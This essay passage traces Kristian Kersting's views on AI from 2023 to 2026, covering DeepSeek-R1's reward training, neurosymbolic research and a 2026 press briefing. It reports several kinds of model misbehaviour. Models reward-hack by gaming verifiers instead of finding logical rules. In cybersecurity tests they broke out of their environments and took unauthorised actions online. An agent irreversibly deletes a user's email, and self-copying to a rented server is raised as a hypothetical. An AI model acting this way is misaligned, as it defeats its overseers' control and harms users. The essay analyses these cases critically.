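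Heesen did not think a system had to resemble a human to be harmful. She said it might already have a certain autonomy and get out of control through feedback loops. She regarded this as a matter of product safety, as with surgical robots, which are strictly controlled. Hoos pointed to the danger of people crediting systems with abilities they do not have and acting accordingly. In that case, the lack of understanding is part of the problem. Kersting later gave a similar example in *Huge opportunities and real challenges* (2026), that of an agent that tidies an inbox and irrevocably deletes five years of email.

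None of these harms comes close to extinction. To cause extinction, a system would have to keep doing damage while people tried to stop it, and one that plans badly would probably fail. Kersting's doubts about the models of 2023 were therefore some evidence against an imminent catastrophe, but little evidence about later models with more abilities. At the Science Media Center in August 2026, he said that intelligence makes a system neither good nor evil and that greater abilities bring both more benefit and more risk.

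## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models, agents and a more hopeful tone

The chatbots Kersting discussed in December 2023 mostly answered questions. Over the next three years, developers trained language models to work through problems in steps and gave them tools for taking actions. Kersting became more positive about the technology, though he still thought it lacked something.

### Strange answers and who checks them

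Börsen-Zeitung's *Who will check the AI checking system?* is an undated interview, probably from about the time the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Kersting blamed the "strange and distorted answers" of AI systems on their training data. He said that people sometimes behave strangely and the data reflect this, and that some of the data are unrepresentative because they come mainly from the Western world.

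This explains bias better than it explains hallucination, since a model trained only on true sentences could still make things up.

He also expected one of the next big datasets to contain 100 billion images, far more than people could look through. Other AI systems would have to check the images, and he asked who would then check those systems. The problem soon arose in training language models too.

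### DeepSeek-R1 and learning by reward

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Kersting discussed it the following month on MCML's *Digdeep Podcast* (2025). In September, after *Nature* published the study behind R1, he wrote a statement for the Science Media Center, which TU Darmstadt's *A sports car at half price* (2025) summarises. He compared R1 to a car with the performance of a Ferrari at half the price, and thought the efficiency of its training mattered most.

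Instead of asking people which answers they preferred, DeepSeek gave its model problems with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics. The model makes several attempts at each problem and the program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. As Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) explains, DeepSeek did without a separate algorithm for scoring the attempts. The method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

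Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. Correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the model improves only on problems it sometimes solves. If attempts that include a check of the working succeed more often, the model learns to check its working without anyone showing it how to reason.

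Kersting said that R1 learned "largely" without human feedback. The word "largely" is correct because DeepSeek added a stage of training under human supervision, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:DeepSeek-R1 AIモデルの背後にある科学*, a Japanese summary of the study. Kersting also said people remained important for quality, copyright, security and style.

Kersting called DeepSeek's R1 a turning point. In 2024, he said, "more data and computing power brought hardly any noticeable progress". After R1, by his account, the field turned to thought processes, training time and better methods, and even OpenAI and Google adapted their strategies. This gives DeepSeek too much credit for the change, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek's openness mattered more, because it let others download the model and published the training method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher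 at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of the work in 2025 on reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in language models.

Kersting saw particular promise in programming, where assistants based on R1 could improve code and help beginners get started. The main weakness he named was reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect the reward without doing the task. He compared it to a taxi driver who takes detours to raise the fare. A language model might learn to give answers that seem helpful but are wrong. Cleaner data would not remove this source of error.

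His examples from R1-Zero, an earlier version trained by reward alone, fit less well. R1-Zero mixed languages and got stuck in repetition, but it need not have tricked anyone, because the reward didn't cover readability and a solution that switches between English and Chinese can still be correct.

Kersting later helped to produce better evidence as a co-author of *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), which studied tasks where a model has to work out a logical rule from examples. Models trained with automatically checked rewards systematically gave up looking for the rule. If a checker only tests whether a proposed rule gives the right result for the listed examples, it will also accept a "rule" that just lists each example with its result.

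### Reasonable AI and the two systems

Kersting's answer to such weaknesses is the research cluster Reasonable Artificial Intelligence. Germany's excellence programme selected it for funding in May 2025, as TU Darmstadt (2025) announced. According to the German Research Foundation (DFG), five other universities take part, and Kersting is a spokesperson alongside Mira Mezini and Marcus Rohrbach. One of the laboratories uses cognitive science to design tests of the cluster's progress.

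The project description published by Exzellenzstrategie, the excellence programme, says that current AI systems do not keep learning from experience and need frequent, expensive retraining. It also calls them brittle. A program that can beat the world champion at Go can also be easy to trick. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine repeatedly beat a leading Go program by slowly encircling its stones, a plan that a human opponent would have noticed. The description also says that ChatGPT can write long, coherent texts and still lack simple common sense.

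A puzzle that Kahneman made famous illustrates the cluster's aim of joining his two systems. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, an answer that comes from System 1. Using the slower System 2, they can call the ball's price x and solve x + (x + 1) = 1.10, which gives 5 cents. In his Giessen abstract of November 2025, Kersting described the goal as an AI "that not only recognises but also understands", which he evidently thought existing systems did not yet do.

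Kersting argued against relying on size alone at a Protestant Academy event in Frankfurt before February 2026. According to *AI is changing everything*, an account by hessian.AI, he objected that the supply of data is not keeping up with what the models need, that energy use is rising and that computing power is becoming concentrated. He wanted to assemble AI from different parts, "a bit like playing with Lego".

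Reasoning models make Kersting's case harder to argue. R1's written steps look much like System 2 thinking, yet the same network produces them one token at a time, with no separate logic component. Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group on AI safety in Tübingen, said at the Science Media Center in August 2026 that reward-based training had taken models from failing at mathematics to a university-level understanding of it in about two years. Nobody had to build the laws of logic into them first. Kersting can fairly reply that the training relied on explicit rules, because a program with fixed rules decided which answers were correct. Neurosymbolic researchers want such rules to work alongside the network not only in training but also when people use it. Since R1, the best arguments for this approach have been about reliability and cost, because the models turned out to reason much better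 than their critics had expected.

In his 2025 statement, Kersting said reinforcement learning was probably the key tool for getting machines to "think" better (the quotation marks are his). He described the cluster's work as an extension of R1's basic idea.

### From talking to acting

In March 2026 Kersting wrote a short comment for Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts. "AI systems no longer just talk, they act", he wrote. Someone can ask an agent to find and submit a hotel bill, and the agent will do so step by step, whatever the bill's format. He wrote that this had made real what Allen Newell and Herbert Simon dreamed of in 1959, the year of their General Problem Solver, a program that broke a goal into smaller goals.

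An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, such as a search of the inbox, and a program carries it out. The result is added to the text from which the model predicts its next command, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Kersting warned of an accident in which five years of email are lost. This could happen because an instruction to tidy the inbox does not specify which messages matter, and the program carries out bad commands as well as good ones. A user can check a chatbot's false sentence before relying on it, but an agent may delete the emails before anyone looks.

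### Neither euphoria nor alarmism

Kersting spoke at much greater length at the Science Media Center briefing of 25 August 2026, with Geiping and Anne Lauscher, a professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg. The center published a machine-made transcript and warned that it contains errors. A search found no edited version. The transcript sometimes gives Geiping's name as "Galpin", for example, so quotations from it may be slightly inexact.

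Samantha Hofmann, the moderator, asked whether people were right to worry that language models could do great harm to society. Kersting said the potential for harm was real but the opportunities were very large, and he wanted "neither euphoria nor alarmism". He thought the evidence on both harm and benefit was still at an early stage. He also reminded the journalists that AI companies preparing to go public want to make money. That is a good reason to check what they say, but such a company may either exaggerate the power of its models or play down their accidents.

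When Lauscher said that giving models tools and internet access increased the risk, Kersting asked whether anyone had measured this. He said he heard a lot about risks and then always saw that the world went on. He added that he was partly playing the opposing side, as he had in 2023. His request for measurement was reasonable, but the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that new kinds of system are safe. Lauscher answered that greater ability alone did not make models riskier. She was concerned about the combination of a model, its tools and the job people give it.

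### Whether a model needs a motive

In the weeks before the briefing, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed that, during cybersecurity tests, models had broken into real computer systems or taken unauthorised actions on the internet. Geiping said the models had done this mainly to solve their test tasks, "because they were motivated to". Kersting interrupted to say that models have no motivation, because that would mean having interests of their own and being in some sense self-aware, and "we are not there yet". He then said, more cautiously, that nobody knows this.

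Geiping was willing to drop the word. He said that instrumental goals, meaning steps that help reach another goal, were enough to describe what had happened. The model's task was to exploit a particular weakness, and going onto the internet helped it do that. He considered the choice of words semantic and of little importance to how the systems work.

Geiping is right about predicting behaviour. An opponent who assumes that a chess program will take an undefended queen will play better than one who doesn't, even though the program has no wish to win. Kersting's own comparison between reward hacking and a dishonest taxi driver works the same way, since it predicts what a model will do from what its training rewards. His objection is stronger on responsibility. He said the word "escape" suggests a prisoner who knows about the prison, and such talk can draw attention away from the people who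 built the test.

He made that point by imagining a crash test at the TÜV, Germany's vehicle inspection service. If the car drove through the wall and hit a spectator, people would ask whether the safety precautions had been adequate, not marvel at how capable the car was. He wondered why the press so rarely asked the same question about AI tests.

The comparison is fair to the testers' critics, but it leaves out how quickly the models had changed. Geiping said that half a year earlier nobody had thought a model could break out of the test environment OpenAI was using. Earlier models could work on a task for perhaps a few hours, he said, whereas the new ones could search for weaknesses for days or weeks. The environment had contained all earlier models, so the breakout reflected both its weaknesses and the new models' abilities. Geiping accepted that the developers should have used safer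 environments and more monitoring, and pointed out that they can always test a system without an internet connection.

Kersting also got an important detail wrong when he said that Anthropic had turned down its safety measures and explicitly told the models to try to get out. The first part is largely true. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it deliberately ran the models without cyber safeguards. But it also says in its report on the investigation that the models kept their safety training and lacked only the usual filters and monitoring.

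The second part of Kersting's version contradicts the company's account. In a blog post of 30 July, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's statement that the prompts had described the environment as a simulation with no internet access (Willison (2026) also covers the OpenAI case). The environment was connected because of a misconfiguration. The British institute deliberately gave the model internet access in its test, but did not authorise what the model did with it. The companies' accounts are not independent, as Lauscher pointed out, but Kersting offered no other source for his version.

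### A recipe without an oven

In 2023, Kersting had used pizza as an example of what AI could not do. He now used it to argue for a way to keep AI safe. Existing systems can tell you how to bake a pizza, he said, but they cannot bake one because they have no oven. Similarly, a model that could explain how to make a biological weapon could not make one, at least for now, because it has no arms. He concluded that society could regulate AI in fairly traditional ways, by deciding where to use which system. For example, a model that operates a factory machine may not need any information about biology.

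This is good advice for a factory, but it helps less against misuse, because a person who wants the weapon can do the physical work. They would still need materials and laboratory skill, which are a real obstacle whether or not the AI has a body. The argument fails for software, since an agent with internet access already has the means to act. Geiping raised the possibility that a model might copy itself onto a rented server, but stressed that this was still hypothetical and that no developer had yet lost a model this way.

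### Why rules are hard to write down

A journalist asked whether developers could write values into a model in machine-readable form. Geiping said that a neural network learns from examples and situations, and that it has no place to insert a rule word for word. Kersting disagreed and warned against calling things impossible too quickly.

He admitted that rules are difficult, and suggested that people try listing the conditions for a car to start. The list might begin with a turned key, fuel and a charged battery. Then someone remembers the spark plugs, or that a neighbour's child may have pushed a potato into the exhaust pipe, and the list keeps growing. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. He also mentioned the ramification problem, which concerns the indirect effects of an action. Starting the car turns the engine, but it also warms the garage and fills it with dangerous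 fumes, which a rule about the engine alone would leave out.

One old remedy is to write that a car starts when someone turns the key *unless something is abnormal*. That keeps the rule short, but somebody still has to recognise what is abnormal. Neural networks are good at this because they learn from many cases. In a neurosymbolic system, the network can detect whether the situation is abnormal, and an explicit rule determines what follows.

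Suppose the agent in the inbox must ask the user before any irreversible step the user has not approved. A network estimates a 0.9 probability that a command is irreversible and a 0.2 probability that the user has approved it. If the two judgements are independent, the probability that the rule applies is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so a program set to stop at anything above 0.05 will ask the user. People can read and change this rule, which they cannot do with a network's internal values. But the rule still depends on the network's estimates. If the network wrongly puts the probability of irreversible deletion at 0.01, the result is 0.008, so the program does not ask and the emails are lost.

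Kersting gave two examples from research. The first, which appears in the transcript as "Lava Guard", is almost certainly LlavaGuard, a system from his Darmstadt group. Users describe in words what counts as safe or unsafe, and the system checks a collection of images against that description. This partly addresses his earlier worry about 100 billion images, but leaves open who would check the system's own judgments. The second example is a method that works inside a network, using logical rules to reduce activity linked to an unwanted concept when that activity rises.

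These cases support his claim that developers can do more than supply examples and hope. They don't show that the methods are dependable, and he did not say that such methods were always the solution. Lauscher agreed that people can steer values to some degree, but called the usual methods brittle. Changing one behaviour can alter others, she said, and training a model on insecure program code may even lead it to make racist statements. Another difficulty, she said, is that people are inconsistent about their own values, so a society has to decide what it wants before anyone can write it down.

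Kersting added that anyone who wants to learn must sometimes be allowed to make mistakes. This is reasonable when people can undo the mistake, but his own example of the deleted emails shows why it cannot be a general rule.

### Playing football instead of commenting on it

Kersting's tone changed most clearly on science. In December 2023 he had compared progress in mathematics to chess and said it was not essential. In August 2026 he was excited by how AI was advancing mathematics and drug development, and he predicted many scientific breakthroughs. He said he was enormously proud of what AI researchers had achieved. He gave no new date for artificial general intelligence.

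Much of his optimism was a call to action. He complained that Germans stood on the touchline like 84 million national football coaches, and said he would rather play. He also asked why an American company should want Europe to become strong in AI. He had an interest here too, since his department works on Soofi, a family of European language models for which the German economics ministry is providing 20 million euros, according to TU Darmstadt (2026). Kersting named Soofi, which appears in the transcript as "so viel" ("so much"), only when a journalist asked, but he had already said he was helping to build a model, and he mentioned several competing projects.

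He was just as keen on a German AI safety institute, an independent body that could test models as the British institute does. Lauscher had just called for more independent tests. The companies controlled what the public learned about the summer's incidents, which supports both her argument and his. Kersting said the institute should be located where the expertise was. He did not mention that he had helped write a detailed concept for such an institute, described in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, or that Darmstadt was one of four cities competing to host it, according to Tech Policy Press.

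Pralle, Frei and colleagues' *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026) reports that the government had already decided in principle on 8 June. A week after the briefing, Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) announced that the institute had opened in the capital.
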